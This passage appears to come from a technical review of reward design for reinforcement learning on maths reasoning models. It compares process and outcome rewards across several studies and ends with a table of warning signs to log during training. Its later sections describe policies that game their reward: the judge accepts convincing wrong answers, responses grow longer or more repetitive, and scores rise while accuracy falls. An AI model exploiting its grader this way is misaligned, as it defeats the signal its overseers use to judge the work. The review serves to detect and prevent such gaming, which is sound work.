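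The most useful missing comparison is with AVSPO. Tan and colleagues call the two methods complementary but didn't combine them. A natural design would use the rubric in all-correct groups and virtual rewards in all-wrong ones. This combination should be compared with each method alone and with DAPO with dynamic sampling, using the same policy and total computing time. If virtual rewards alone prevented the late decline, a team that cares only about final answers wouldn't need the judge.

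It would also help if a different team ran the comparison with its own code, problems and judge, because Tan and colleagues tuned PAPO for their setup but took most of the competing methods' settings from the original papers.

### Where process rewards did worse

*Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026) compared process and outcome rewards on a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, trained with GRPO on GSM8K for 580 training steps with five rollouts per problem. A program computed the process reward, without a judge, by comparing the calculations in each rollout with those in the reference solution. The reward was the share of steps that matched, with a penalty if the rollout had more than 1.5 times as many steps as the reference.

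| Reward | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Process only | 63.73 |
| 0.9 process, 0.1 outcome | 61.10 |
| 0.5 process, 0.5 outcome | 57.40 |
| Outcome only | 53.75 |
| 0.1 process, 0.9 outcome | 49.30 |

Process rewards alone gave the highest accuracy, ten points above outcome rewards. But adding a little process reward to an outcome reward made the policy worse than using the outcome reward alone. Palandye and colleagues suspect that the two signals conflicted, but it is hard to see why they would conflict at a weight of 0.1 and not at 0.5. With only one training run per reward, the random seed could have caused the dip.

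The name "process only" is also slightly misleading. The last calculation in a GSM8K solution usually produces the answer, so a reward for matching the calculations also rewards the right answer. This reward is closer to one that gives partial credit than to one that ignores correctness.

The quality of the reasoning tells a different story from the accuracy. Palandye and colleagues examined solutions to 45 of the test problems:

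| Reward | Solutions with valid reasoning (%) | Steps that match the reference (%) | Deviation from the reference length (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 56 | 79 | 3.00 |
| Process only | 22 | 64 | 6.49 |
| Outcome only | 40 | 77 | 3.64 |
| 0.9 process, 0.1 outcome | 60 | 84 | 3.49 |

The process-only policy came last on all three measures. Even the share of matching steps, which its reward was supposed to increase, was lower than before training. Palandye and colleagues claim the opposite in their abstract, that process rewards produced more valid steps and lengths closer to the reference. The sample is small (22 per cent is 10 of 45 solutions and 40 per cent is 18), but it does not support that claim. They describe the solutions as wordy, with repeated steps and contradictions.

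Basing a tenth of the total reward on outcomes was associated with an increase in valid reasoning from 22 to 60 per cent. Cheng and colleagues found something similar when they added answers for a tenth of their problems, although they used a trained PRM and much larger policies. Neither experiment tested a written rubric.

Rahman and colleagues report a null result from a setup closer to rubric grading. Training on the verdicts of their best PRM, which explains its reasoning, beat answer checking. Training on the verdicts of a version that marked steps without giving explanations averaged 44.1 per cent over six benchmarks, compared with 43.9 for answer checking. On the training curves for three of those benchmarks, it did worse than answer checking, at 34.0 per cent compared with 38. Yet the version without explanations was better at finding errors in a standard test, scoring 67.5 against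 65.7 for the one with them. A team therefore can't choose a grader by its test score alone and has to try it in training.

### What to watch during a run

These experiments compare finished runs, but a team also needs to notice trouble while it can still act. The amount of warning varies widely. In Tan and colleagues' judge-only run, responses began to lengthen 300 steps before the final crash. In Cheng and colleagues' repetition collapse, the first accepted repetitive answers appeared only four steps before accuracy fell. Someone checking a dashboard once a day would not catch the second case in time, so the training program should pause automatically when warning signs appear. It should also keep several recent copies of the policy, because a single copy may already have the problem.

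Across 245 runs, He and colleagues found that the average share of silent groups over the first 100 steps explained 62 per cent of the variation in final accuracy. The runs differed in model size, problem difficulty and group size, all of which can affect both the share of silent groups and final accuracy. A high early share is therefore a reason to reconsider the training problems, but it does not reliably predict how a single run will end.

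PAPO never sends its judge wrong answers, so a team has to send the judge a small random sample of them to find out whether it has started to accept convincing ones. The human checks can also be small. If 10 per cent of the top scores are undeserved, a random sample of twenty top-scoring rollouts has an 88 per cent chance of including at least one with an undeserved score.

The warning signs below come from the runs described so far, and each team will have to adjust them to its own baseline.

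| What to log | Warning sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Share of groups without signal | It climbs steadily, as it did from about 40 to 69 per cent of rollouts under GRPO | Check whether the groups are all correct or all wrong. Replace mastered problems, or try dynamic sampling, a rubric for all-correct groups or virtual rewards |
| Judge score and held-out accuracy | The score rises over several evaluations while accuracy stays flat or falls | Pause, return to a copy from before the two diverged, and read wrong answers with high scores. Lower or remove the rubric's weight until the cause is clear |
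| Response length | Responses grow without a gain in accuracy, or the judge prefers the longer of two equally good solutions | Compare score with length among solutions to the same problem. Correct the rubric or the judge before adding a length penalty |
| Number of steps | The average drifts towards one, or rises while the mathematics stays the same | Look for a reward or baseline that depends on the step count, and change the formula |
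| Repetition | The answer checker accepts even a few highly repetitive responses | Pause automatically and restore an earlier copy. Read samples by hand, because a filter for exact repetition misses paraphrases |
| Truncation | Correct responses start to reach the length limit, or the judge runs out of room | Give no process credit to incomplete responses. Make sure the judge can read a full-length response before raising the limit |
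| Fresh human checks of the judge | Undeserved high scores are more common than in the check before training | Rewrite the rubric or replace the judge, test it on the new rollouts, and restart from a copy that predates the exploit |
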